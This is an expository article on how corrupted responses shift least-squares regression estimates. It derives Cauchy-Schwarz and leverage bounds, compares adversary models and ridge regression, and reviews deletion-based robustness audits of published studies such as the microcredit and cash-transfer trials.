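# How far corrupted responses can shift a least-squares regression, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bounds on that shift

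## Linear regression with corrupted responses

Linear regression predicts one number from several others. An analyst collects n past cases, each with a response y, the number to predict, and an input x, a list of p known quantities. The analyst then looks for p coefficients that turn the input into a good guess at the response. A review site might predict the rating a customer will give a restaurant from its price, its distance and the customer's earlier ratings. Most fits use least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (Norman, Weinberger and Levy, 2022) credits least squares to Gauss's work of 1809.

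Least squares uses every recorded response as it stands, so false responses can shift the fitted coefficients. Deliberate tampering is one cause, and Norman and colleagues also list extreme events and malfunctioning sensors. Researchers use the term "adversary" in all these cases, because a bound that holds against a malicious opponent also holds against a broken instrument that can alter the responses to the same extent.

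### The model

Write the n inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the n responses as a vector $y$. The model is

$$y = X\beta^* + \xi + b .$$

Here $\beta^*$ contains the p true coefficients. The vector $\xi$ contains the noise, the ordinary random error in each response, which has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the noise level). The vector $b$ contains the corruptions and is zero except on a set $S$ of $\varepsilon n$ responses, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted fraction. For a single case, the model is $y_i = x_i^\top\beta^* + \xi_i + b_i$, where $x_i^\top\beta^*$ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. The analyst sees only $X$ and $y$, and knows neither $S$ nor $\beta^*$.

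Adding $b_i$ can also represent replacing a response. If an honest rating of 4 becomes a 1, then $b_i = -3$. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model*, write the model in nearly this form and let the altered responses take any value.

The inputs are clean unless stated otherwise: the adversary may read them, perhaps, but cannot change them. That suits a site which keeps its own record of prices and distances and relies on strangers for the ratings. (An adversary who can rewrite inputs as well poses a harder problem, which comes later.)

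### Least squares and its residuals

Least squares picks the $\beta$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives p equations, $X^\top X\hat\beta = X^\top y$. As long as no input is an exact combination of the others, they have one solution:

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The residual of case $i$ is $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta$, the part of $y_i$ that the fit does not explain. Since $\hat\beta$ is linear in $y$, the corruption $b$ adds a separate term to the clean fit, and that term is the shift.

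Suppose a single input takes the values 1, 2 and 2, the true coefficient is 2 and there is no noise, so the clean responses are 2, 4 and 4. The least-squares fit is $(1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 4)/(1+4+4) = 18/9 = 2$, which is the true coefficient. If an adversary raises the last response from 4 to 7, then $b = (0,0,3)$ and the fit becomes $24/9 \approx 2.67$, with residuals of about −0.67, −1.33 and 1.67. The corrupted case has a residual of only 1.67, although the corruption was 3, because the fit has moved towards it. The other two cases, which used to fit perfectly, now have nonzero residuals. A large residual therefore suggests corruption but does not prove it, which matters for every method that uses residuals to find corrupted responses.

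### Two ways to measure a coefficient error

Let $\delta$ be the difference between two coefficient vectors, for instance $\hat\beta - \beta^*$. The obvious measure of its size, the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), depends on the units of the covariates. For example, recording a distance covariate in metres instead of kilometres divides its coefficient by 1000 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

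The prediction norm avoids this. It is the root-mean-square change that $\delta$ causes in the predictions:

$$\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{pred}} = \sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i (x_i^\top\delta)^2} = \sqrt{\delta^\top\hat\Sigma\,\delta}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \tfrac1n X^\top X .$$

In the tiny example, the coefficient moved by 0.67. The three predictions moved by 0.67, 1.33 and 1.33, so the prediction norm of the change is about 1.15.

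For new cases, we replace the average over the data with an expectation over a fresh input, and $\hat\Sigma$ with $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. According to the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), the expected squared error of any fitted function on a fresh case is the sum of a part that no predictor can remove and the mean squared gap between the fitted function and the true one. For a linear model with clean fresh responses, the first part is $\sigma^2$ and the second is the squared prediction norm $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$, which is therefore the extra error due to wrong coefficients.

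*Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to prefer this norm. In directions where the inputs vary more, the data carry more signal against the same noise, so we should expect a smaller coefficient error, and the norm accounts for this. The two measures agree when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works in this setting because it assumes independent Gaussian inputs that each have variance 1.

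In general one can convert between them. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, which are the smallest and largest mean squares of the inputs along any direction of unit length. Then

$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_{\mathrm{pred}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

When $\lambda_{\min}$ is near zero, predictions can be accurate even if the coefficients are not. Suppose two inputs are always equal. Only the sum of their coefficients affects a prediction, so $\delta = (1,-1)$ has length 1.41 but a prediction norm of zero. Norman and colleagues therefore treat prediction and estimation as separate problems, and guarantee accurate coefficients only when the inputs vary in every direction.

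### The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

Almost every bound on the shift rests on one inequality, which Cauchy published for finite sums in 1821. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with inner product $\langle u,v\rangle = \sum_i u_i v_i$,

$$|\langle u,v\rangle| \le \|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2 .$$

If $v = 0$, both sides are zero. Otherwise set $t = \langle u,v\rangle/\|v\|_2^2$ and expand a square, which cannot be negative:

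$$0 \le \|u - tv\|_2^2 = \|u\|_2^2 - 2t\langle u,v\rangle + t^2\|v\|_2^2 = \|u\|_2^2 - \frac{\langle u,v\rangle^2}{\|v\|_2^2} .$$

Rearranging and taking square roots gives the result. Equality holds exactly when one vector is a multiple of the other, since for $v \neq 0$ that is the only way $u - tv$ can vanish.

For a corruption of fixed length, an adversary shifts the coefficient most by making the corruption parallel to the inputs, which is the equality case of Cauchy-Schwarz. In the example, the input vector $(1,2,2)$ and the corruption $(0,0,3)$ both have length 3, and their inner product is 6, below the Cauchy-Schwarz bound of 9. An adversary who could change all three responses could instead choose $b = (1,2,2)$, which has the same length. The inner product would then be 9, and the fitted coefficient would be $27/9 = 3$ instead of 2.67.

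Entries where $b_i = 0$ add nothing to the sum of the $u_i b_i$, so we can delete them from both vectors before applying the inequality. For the original attack, this leaves only the third entries and gives a bound of $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, which is exact. The inequality also holds for random variables $U$ and $V$, with expectations in place of sums: $|\mathbb{E}[UV]| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[U^2]\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]}$.

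### What the adversary can see

The damage a given number of corrupted responses can do depends on what the adversary knows when choosing them. Papers use different terms, but most settings reduce to three. *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (Mukhoty, Dey and Kar, 2022) distinguishes them by the order of events.

A location-choosing adversary acts after all the data have been generated. It inspects the full dataset, picks which $\varepsilon n$ responses to alter, and sets their new values. Mukhoty and colleagues let this adversary know $\beta^*$ as well. An employee of the review site who is paid to promote one restaurant and has write access to the whole table of ratings comes close to this adversary, because they can look for the few ratings that sway the fit most. In the sequential version for online problems, data arrive one round at a time. The adversary in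 *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (2020) sees the history and the current clean value before deciding what to add to that value, but it cannot see future data.

A random-location adversary cannot choose which responses can be corrupted, but may choose the false values after seeing the inputs. Mukhoty and colleagues give the example of malware on users' machines, where the attacker cannot choose which machines are infected but can manipulate whatever the infected machines send. Their attacker sees the entire data set before choosing the false values. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a simpler model, in which each response is corrupted independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and a corrupted response comes from an arbitrary distribution that may depend on its own input. The number of corruptions is then only approximately $\varepsilon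 n$. They also describe an intermediate case, where the probability of corruption varies with the input and only its average must equal $\varepsilon$. The adversary can then concentrate on the inputs where a false response does the most harm.

An oblivious adversary chooses the corruptions without seeing the data. In the model of Norman and colleagues, this adversary knows $\beta^*$ and the distributions of the inputs and the noise, but not the values drawn. The corruptions need not be independent of one another. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), which studies the related problem of testing an average, lets an oblivious adversary coordinate them. A natural example of oblivious corruption is a sensor with an electrical fault that adds spikes to its readings regardless of what it is measuring.

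Diakonikolas and colleagues define "oblivious" corruption in two ways. A fault may add a random error to the reading, or it may replace the reading, as when a stuck sensor reports zero regardless of the true value. In the second case the reported value doesn't depend on the input, but the corruption $b_i$ does, because $b_i$ is the difference between zero and a true value that varies with the input. Here "oblivious" means the first kind, where $b$ is independent of the inputs. The stuck sensor therefore counts as a random-location adversary, although it doesn't choose its values strategically.

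Apart from variation in the number of corruptions, each of these adversaries can do whatever the next one can. A guarantee against the location-choosing adversary therefore holds against all three, and an impossibility result is strongest when it holds even for an oblivious adversary.

### Three limits on the corruption

If an adversary could change every response by any amount, estimation would be impossible, so every result assumes some limit. The most common assumption is that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the responses are corrupted, though these can take any value. If a fraud ring controls 50 of the 1,000 accounts that rate a restaurant, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

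A second limit is a cap $M$ on how far any one response can move. Rating scales impose such a cap. On a scale of one to five stars, no edit can change a rating by more than $M = 4$, and an honest 3 can move by only 2. Some methods need a cap. Mukhoty and colleagues cite an earlier estimator whose guarantee requires one, and claim that their own method tolerates corruptions of unbounded size.

The third limit is on the total squared size, $\sum_i b_i^2 \le B^2$, which means that the vector $b$ has length at most $B$. Someone who jams the radio link from a set of analogue sensors faces this kind of limit, because they have finite energy and a signal's energy is proportional to the sum of its squared amplitudes. Online learning uses a related limit called the corruption budget. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives this budget to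 the learner in advance.

The first two limits together imply the third, because $\varepsilon n$ corruptions of size at most $M$ have a total squared size of at most $\varepsilon n M^2$. For the fraud ring, this bound is $50 \cdot 16 = 800$. The third limit does not imply either of the first two, because a jammer limited only to a total squared size of 800 could move all 1,000 responses by 0.89 each, or a single one by 28.

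### Conditions on the inputs

Even when the inputs are clean, a false response does more harm at an extreme input than at a typical one, and an adversary who can choose which responses to corrupt will target the extreme inputs. Most theorems therefore assume that extreme inputs are rare, in one of two senses. Both compare $v^\top x$, the input measured along an arbitrary direction $v$, with its root-mean-square size $s = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v^\top x)^2]}$.

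Inputs are sub-Gaussian if, in every direction, their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a bell curve. Formally, there is a constant $K$ such that for every $v$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{(v^\top x)^2}{K^2 s^2}\right)\right] \le 2 .$$

It follows that $|v^\top x|$ exceeds $tKs$ with probability at most $2e^{-t^2}$. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with $K^2 = 8/3$, and bounded inputs also satisfy it, though perhaps with a large $K$. Liu and colleagues treat sub-Gaussian distributions as part of a wider family, the sub-Weibull distributions, which has a second parameter that permits heavier tails. The noise $\xi_i$ is also called sub-Gaussian, at level $\sigma$, if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\xi_i}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. Gaussian noise meets this condition with equality.

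Having bounded fourth moments is a much weaker condition than sub-Gaussianity. It requires only a constant $C$ such that $\mathbb{E}[(v^\top x)^4] \le C s^4$ in every direction. For Gaussian inputs, $C = 3$. For a single input with Student's t distribution on five degrees of freedom, whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Gaussian, $C = 9$. Under this condition, the probability that $|v^\top x|$ exceeds $ts$ is at most $C/t^4$, which shrinks slowly as $t$ grows. With $C = 3$, the bound allows 3 inputs in 10,000 to exceed ten times the root-mean-square size, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound with the Gaussian's own $K$ allows about one in $10^{16}$.

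## The exact shift in a least-squares fit

Substituting the model $y = X\beta^* + \xi + b$ into the least-squares formula splits the estimation error into two parts:

$$\hat\beta - \beta^* = \underbrace{(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \xi}_{\text{noise part}} \;+\; \underbrace{(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top b}_{\text{shift}} .$$

The noise part is the error that least squares would have made on clean data. Since $b$ is zero outside the corrupted set $S$, the shift is

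$$\Delta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top b_S ,$$

where $X_S$ and $b_S$ keep only the rows in $S$. The honest cases do limit the damage, because their inputs enter $X^\top X$, but their responses appear nowhere in the formula, and neither do the true coefficients. An adversary who knows the inputs can therefore compute the shift in advance without seeing a single honest response.

The noise part of the error has mean zero, and its mean squared prediction norm is $\sigma^2 p/n$. If the adversary picks $b$ without seeing the noise, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 p/n$ plus the squared norm of the shift. With $\sigma = 1$, ten coefficients and 1,000 cases, the noise part has a typical size of 0.1, and a shift of 0.1 raises the total only to about 0.14. An adversary who sees the responses and knows $\beta^*$ can work out the noise. If it also controls enough responses, it can point the shift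 in the same direction as the noise part, which raises the total to about 0.2.

### The worst corruption for one coefficient

Analysts often care about one coefficient, or one prediction, more than about the whole vector. Let $v$ pick out that quantity. For a coefficient, $v$ has a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere; for a prediction, $v$ is the input of the new case. The quantity moves by

$$v^\top\Delta = \sum_{i\in S} a_i b_i , \qquad a_i = v^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i .$$

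Each response has a fixed weight $a_i$ that depends only on the inputs, and the adversary tries to make the weighted sum of the corruptions large. On clean data, the same weights determine the estimate's standard error, $\sigma\|a\|_2$, where $a$ is the vector of all $n$ weights.

If the corruptions have no size limit, an adversary can move the fit arbitrarily far by altering one response. Any response with a nonzero weight will do, because $a_i b_i$ grows without bound as $b_i$ grows. At least one weight is nonzero, since the weights satisfy $X^\top a = v$ and $v$ is not zero. Collecting more honest data only means that the adversary needs a larger corruption to cause the same shift. The breakdown point of a method is the smallest fraction of responses that an adversary must alter to move the fit arbitrarily far. For least squares it is $1/n$, the lowest value possible.

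Even an oblivious adversary can shift the fit by any amount. Norman and colleagues give an example with no noise and a single input that equals 0 or 2 with equal probability. The adversary adds $C/\varepsilon$, where $C$ can be any number, to a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the responses. In an infinitely large sample, this raises the fitted coefficient by $C/2$. The example depends on the input having a nonzero mean. If the input took the values −1 and 1 instead, the effects of corruptions at positive and negative inputs would cancel on average, and for a fixed $C$ the shift would approach zero as the sample grew.

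Now suppose that the corruptions have a total squared size of at most $B^2$. By Cauchy-Schwarz,

$$\Big|\sum_{i\in S} a_i b_i\Big| \le \|a_S\|_2\,\|b_S\|_2 \le B\,\|a_S\|_2 ,$$

and the equality case gives the attack, $b_i = B\,a_i/\|a_S\|_2$. The adversary puts the largest changes on the responses with the largest weights. If it can choose which k responses to alter, it takes the k with the largest $|a_i|$. If it can alter all n, the maximum is $B\|a\|_2$, which is $B/\sigma$ standard errors, whatever the inputs and the sample size.

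Under a cap $M$ on each response, the best attack is cruder. Every term $a_i b_i$ is at most $M|a_i|$, so the adversary moves each response by the full $M$, in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the maximum is

$$M\sum_{i\in S}|a_i| .$$

The best targets are again the responses with the k largest weights. Cauchy-Schwarz with $B = M\sqrt{k}$ also bounds the shift, but overestimates it unless the k weights are equal in size.

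Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five cases with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and responses $y = 2x$, so the clean slope is 2. The squared inputs sum to 10, so the weight of each response in the slope is $x_i/10$, which gives weights of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

| What the adversary may do | Worst corruption $b$ | Rise in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Change one response by 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | 1 |
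| Change two, total length 5 | (−3.54, 0, 0, 0, 3.54) | 1.41 |
| Change all five, total length 5 | (−3.16, −1.58, 0, 1.58, 3.16) | 1.58 |
| Change two, each by at most 5 | (−5, 0, 0, 0, 5) | 2 |
| Change all five, each by at most 5 | (−5, −5, 0, 5, 5) | 3 |

When the total length of the corruption vector is fixed, corrupting more responses soon adds little to the largest possible shift, because the extra responses have small weights. If the corruption in each response is capped separately instead, every additional response with a nonzero weight raises the largest possible shift by its cap times the absolute value of its weight.

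The middle response has no effect on this slope, because a line through the origin predicts zero at $x = 0$ regardless of the data. If the fit includes an intercept, the slope weights stay the same because these inputs average zero, but every response gets a weight of 1/5 in the intercept. Adding 5 to the middle response then raises the whole line by 1. The attack (−5, 0, 0, 0, 5) shifts the slope as far as two capped changes can but leaves the intercept unchanged, so an analyst who checks only one coefficient can miss a large shift in another.

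### Leverage and the hat matrix

The fitted values are also linear in the responses:

$$\hat y = X\hat\beta = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it puts the hat on $y$. It is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once ($H^2 = H$), because a second fit to values that already lie on the fitted surface returns them unchanged. Its ith diagonal entry is the leverage of case $i$,

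$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i .$$

Raising $y_i$ by 1 raises that case's fitted value by its leverage, $h_i$. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $p$, so their average is $p/n$.

Suppose the adversary adds $c$ to response $i$ and leaves the rest alone. The fitted values change by $c$ times the ith column of $H$, and the squared length of that change is

$$c^2\sum_j H_{ji}^2 = c^2 (H^2)_{ii} = c^2 h_i .$$

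The vector of fitted values therefore moves a distance of $|c|\sqrt{h_i}$. In the five-case example without an intercept, the leverages are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Adding 5 to the last response changes the fitted values by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This vector of changes has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which equals $5\sqrt{0.4}$.

Leverage also limits how far a corrupted response can shift any single coefficient. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the vectors $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}v$ and $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}x_i$ gives $|a_i| \le \sqrt{h_i}\,\|a\|_2$, so a corruption of size $c$ moves a coefficient by at most $(|c|/\sigma)\sqrt{h_i}$ standard errors. With ten coefficients and 1,000 cases, a case of average leverage has $h_i = 0.01$. Corrupting its response by ten times the noise level moves no coefficient by more than one standard error.

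The corrupted case's own residual changes by only $c(1-h_i)$. In the earlier example with inputs 1, 2 and 2, the third case had leverage 4/9, so a corruption of 3 left a residual of only 1.67. As leverage approaches 1, the corruption's effect on the residuals approaches 0. A case has leverage exactly 1 if the model includes an input that equals 1 for that case and 0 for every other. The extra coefficient makes the model fit that case's response exactly, so the residual is zero even if the response is corrupted.

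For corruption of several responses, the matching statement is Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\|b\|_2^2 = \|Hb\|_2^2 + \|(I-H)b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the squared change in the fitted values and the second is the squared change in the residuals, so any part of $b$ that does not alter the fit remains in the residuals. An adversary who can change every response can choose $b = X\delta$, which shifts the coefficients by exactly $\delta$ and leaves all the residuals unchanged. This is usually impossible for an adversary who can change only a few responses, because $X\delta$ would have to be zero for every case whose response is not corrupted.

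### What ridge regression can and cannot limit

Least squares is most exposed when the inputs barely vary in some direction. Ridge regression addresses that weakness by adding a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_2^2$ for some $\lambda > 0$, and the same algebra as before gives its shift:

$$\Delta_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top b .$$

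To bound it, use the singular value decomposition of $X$, which matches p perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients with p perpendicular directions in the space of responses. Each matched pair has a singular value $s$, the length of the change in predictions that a unit change in the coefficients causes along that direction. A corruption of length $B$ along one of these response directions shifts the least-squares coefficients by $B/s$ and the ridge coefficients by $Bs/(s^2+\lambda)$. Because $(s-\sqrt\lambda)^2 \ge 0$, the denominator $s^2+\lambda$ is at least $2s\sqrt\lambda$, and the factor $s/(s^2+\lambda)$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. This holds in every direction, so

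$$\|\Delta_\lambda\|_2 \le \frac{\|b\|_2}{2\sqrt\lambda} .$$

The ridge bound does not depend on the inputs. Suppose two inputs are nearly identical and the smallest singular value of the input matrix is 0.1. A corruption of length 5 along the corresponding left singular vector shifts the least-squares coefficients by 50. With $\lambda = 1$, the same corruption shifts the ridge coefficients by about 0.5, and the ridge bound is 2.5.

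Ridge also biases the estimate towards zero, because even on clean responses without noise it multiplies the true coefficient along each direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. In the five-case example $s^2 = 10$. With $\lambda = 10$, the worst shift from a corruption of length 5 falls from 1.58 to 0.79, but the clean slope falls from 2 to 1. An adversary who pushes the slope downwards can now cause a total error of 1.79, compared with 1.58 under least squares. With a single input, the worst total error under ridge is a weighted average of the true coefficient's size and the worst least-squares shift, so the penalty reduces this error only if that shift exceeds the coefficient's size. Such a large shift is plausible for nearly identical inputs but unlikely for a well-measured effect.

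Ridge also leaves the breakdown point at $1/n$, because its shift is still proportional to $b$ and an adversary without a size limit can make the shift arbitrarily large by using a larger corruption.

### Deleting cases as a form of corruption

An analyst who doubts some responses may delete those cases and refit. The shift formula covers this too, because deleting a set $T$ of cases has the same effect as replacing their responses with the predictions of a fit to the remaining data.

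Deleting the cases in $T$ gives the same fit as keeping them and adding $b_i = x_i^\top\hat\beta_{-T} - y_i$ to each of their responses, where $\hat\beta_{-T}$ is the fit without $T$. This corruption changes each $y_i$ in $T$ to $x_i^\top\hat\beta_{-T}$, so the errors of $\hat\beta_{-T}$ on those cases are zero. Since $\hat\beta_{-T}$ also minimises the sum of squared errors on the cases outside $T$, it minimises the total and is the least-squares fit to the altered data.

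Deleting a single case amounts to corrupting its response by the amount $b_i$ that brings its residual $r_i$ to zero. A corruption $b_i$ changes the residual by $(1-h_i)b_i$, where $h_i$ is the case's leverage, so $b_i = -r_i/(1-h_i)$. In the five-case example, adding 5 to the last response makes it 9 and the slope 3. The last residual is then $9 - 6 = 3$ and the leverage is 0.4, so deleting the case amounts to a corruption of $-3/0.6 = -5$, which cancels the added 5 and returns the slope to 2.

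For a larger set, the residuals of the full fit satisfy $X^\top r = 0$, so the cases outside $T$ contribute $X_{-T}^\top r_{-T} = -X_T^\top r_T$. Solving for the coefficients that bring this to zero on the remaining data gives

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-T} = (X_{-T}^\top X_{-T})^{-1}X_T^\top r_T .$$

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, prove a version that also covers ridge regression, with $\lambda I$ added inside the inverse.

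Deleting observations can shift the fit no more than an adversary who can freely choose their responses, and usually shifts it far less. Deletion is still a useful test because it doesn't require guessing what false values an adversary might choose.

### Searching for the worst deletion

Finding the k cases whose deletion moves a coefficient most is hard because there are so many candidate sets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that trying every set of 4 among 400 cases, at one second per fit, would take over 33 years. Their approximation gives each case a weight of 1 and computes how fast the quantity of interest changes as that weight falls. In linear regression this rate is $a_i r_i$, where $a_i$ multiplies the case's response in the formula for the coefficient and $r_i$ is its residual. The method then sorts the cases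 by this score, deletes the top k and refits once. The refit gives the true effect of that deletion, so any reversal is real, though a smaller set might have been enough.

Their most striking example is a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to 0.4. Deleting 15 households changed it to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which is a significant effect in the opposite direction.

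The household shifted the estimate because its profit was extreme, not because it had high leverage. In a comparison of two large groups, every household has a tiny weight, roughly 1/8,250 if half of them received the treatment. To move the estimate by 5 dollars, this household's profit must have been about 40,000 dollars from its group's average. Removing it reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so it accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance.

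Cauchy-Schwarz limits what such deletions can do. To first order, deleting a set $T$ of k cases moves the estimate by

$$\Big|\sum_{i\in T}a_i r_i\Big| \le \sqrt{k}\,\Big(\sum_i a_i^2r_i^2\Big)^{1/2} ,$$

and the last factor is the usual standard error that allows for unequal noise. So k deletions move an estimate by at most about $\sqrt k$ standard errors, and an estimate that lies $t$ standard errors from zero needs at least about $t^2$ deletions to change sign. Broderick and colleagues prove a slightly sharper version. The 15 Mexican households moved the estimate by about 2 standard errors, against a limit of 3.9.

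The first-order score does not account for how $X^\top X$ shrinks as cases are deleted, so it can make a fragile result look robust. Suppose 50 cases have $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, two cases P and Q both have $x = 10$ and $y = 10$, and one case A has $x = 2$ and $y = 12$. The slope through the origin is 0.88. A has the highest score, followed by P and Q, so the method deletes A and P, and the slope falls to 0.67. Deleting P and Q instead would have lowered it to 0.44. P and Q mask each other because either one alone keeps the slope high.

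A greedy search, which deletes the single most influential case, refits and repeats, makes the same mistake here. Deleting A is the best first step, but the search never restores a deleted case. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reports that several approximate methods fail to detect real fragility even with one input and an intercept, for instance when a small clump of points lies far from the rest. The greedy search passed all of that paper's accuracy tests, on both synthetic and real data, but the example above shows that it can still fail.

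For a single input an exact answer is now cheap. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the deletion formula, which for one input is a ratio:

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-T} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin T}x_i^2} .$$

Their algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest ratio, scores each case by $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, selects the k cases with the highest scores, and uses that set's ratio as the next guess. It stops when the set no longer changes, and they prove that the final set is optimal. In the example, starting from $\eta = 0$ selects A and P, with a ratio of 0.215. At $\eta = 0.215$ the scores are about 21 for A and 33 for each of P and Q, so the algorithm switches to P and Q, with a ratio of 0.437, and then stops. Their implementation took under 0.2 seconds on a million cases with 100,000 deletions.

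With several inputs, the algorithm first removes the other inputs' contribution from both the response and the input of interest, then holds the adjusted values fixed during the deletions. The result is exact for the adjusted problem but not for a complete refit. Konrad and Kuschnig applied the algorithm to seven microcredit trials, including the Mexican one. A single deletion reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and 15 deletions are enough in all seven. In the Mongolian trial, greedy search made an early error that later steps did not correct.

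### Certifying that no small deletion matters

Finding 110 cases whose deletion reverses a conclusion does not rule out a set of 10 that would do the same. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) therefore stresses lower bounds on the number of deletions needed to reverse a conclusion. For years such bounds were of little practical use for regressions with more than about three inputs, but Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made them practical for regressions with hundreds of inputs.

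They rescale the inputs so that $X^\top X = I$ and split the deletion formula into the first-order sum and a remainder. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible first-order sum exactly. With $\Sigma_T = X_T^\top X_T$ and a unit vector $v$, Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the remainder by

$$\frac{\|\Sigma_T v\|_2\;\big\|\sum_{i\in T}r_i x_i\big\|_2}{1-\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_T)} ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_T)$, the largest eigenvalue, must be below 1. Their algorithm bounds each of these three quantities over all sets of size k at once, by sorting inner products between cases instead of searching through sets. The resulting limits hold for any data set, although they can be loose.

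The basic method is of little use when the inputs include categories with few members. Martinez's 2022 study uses night-time light seen from space to check whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. It has a separate coefficient for each country and only eight cases from Montenegro. Deleting all eight leaves Montenegro's coefficient undetermined, so the basic method could certify only 7 deletions. A second version, which first subtracts each category's averages and tracks how deletions change them, certified that reversing the study's main conclusion takes at least 29 deletions.

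Rubinstein and Hopkins audited 14 published regressions. Some come from Angelucci and De Giorgi's 2009 study of Mexico's Progresa cash transfers, and others from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which Finkelstein and colleagues reported in 2012.

| Regression | Cases | Smallest reversing set found | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time lights | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
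| Cash transfers, non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, period 10 | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Cash transfers, poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 224 | 119 |
| Cash transfers, poor, period 9 | 9,489 | 314 | 126 |
| Cash transfers, poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon, seven health outcomes | 21,384 to 23,407 | 72 to 257 | 21 to 77 |

The two numbers agree in the second row, so the answer there is exactly 5. In the other rows, the answer lies between them, and for the Oregon outcomes the larger number is more than three times the smaller.

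These certificates also apply when some responses are false. Suppose an adversary altered at most 28 of the responses in the night-time lights data. No deletion of 28 or fewer cases reverses the published sign, so a fit without the altered cases must have the same sign, even though nobody knows which cases those are.

### Why some published results are fragile

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that if the cases are independent, the inputs and responses are sub-Gaussian, and the inputs vary in every direction, then with high probability no deletion of a small share of the cases moves the least-squares fit much. They trace the published reversals to violations of these conditions. In the night-time lights data, the deleted cases come from a few countries and years, so they are far from independent. In the cash-transfer data, the responses have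 heavy tails. The five households that determine the sign of the estimate for non-poor households in period 8 consumed 2,018 pesos on average, against an overall mean of 219 and a standard deviation of 172.

Broderick and colleagues had argued that a regression can be fragile without outliers. In their analysis, deleting a fixed fraction of the data can reverse the sign of any effect that is small enough relative to the noise, even with a correct model and unlimited data. They also found that trimming extreme responses from the cash-transfer data did not always help. The two positions are compatible because one concerns deleting a vanishing share of the data and the other a fixed share, and the cash-transfer regressions contain both kinds of fragility. When Azar and colleagues refitted them with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals, five of the six needed two to six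 times as many deletions to change sign. The sixth still needed only five deletions. Its least-squares estimate was already statistically insignificant, and the Huber estimate was even closer to zero, so deleting a few ordinary cases could change its sign.

An audit searches a huge number of possible deletions for the one that moves a coefficient most, so it will find some movement even in clean data. Konrad and Kuschnig offer a test for whether the movement is excessive. It splits the data left after the deletion into blocks, finds the largest influence in each, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and calculates how likely the observed influence would be under that distribution. In a standard income data set, deleting 325 of 32,561 cases cut the coefficient for men from 0.062 to 0.021, which the test did not flag as excessive. In the Boston house price data, deleting 6 of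 506 cases shrank the coefficient of the crime rate from −0.108 to −0.035, which it did flag (p = 0.001). It also flagged one sparrow among 1,295 in a regression relating head length to leg length. Deleting that bird raised the slope from 0.011 to 0.219. Someone may have entered its two measurements in the wrong columns.

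## The Cauchy-Schwarz bound and the fraction corrupted

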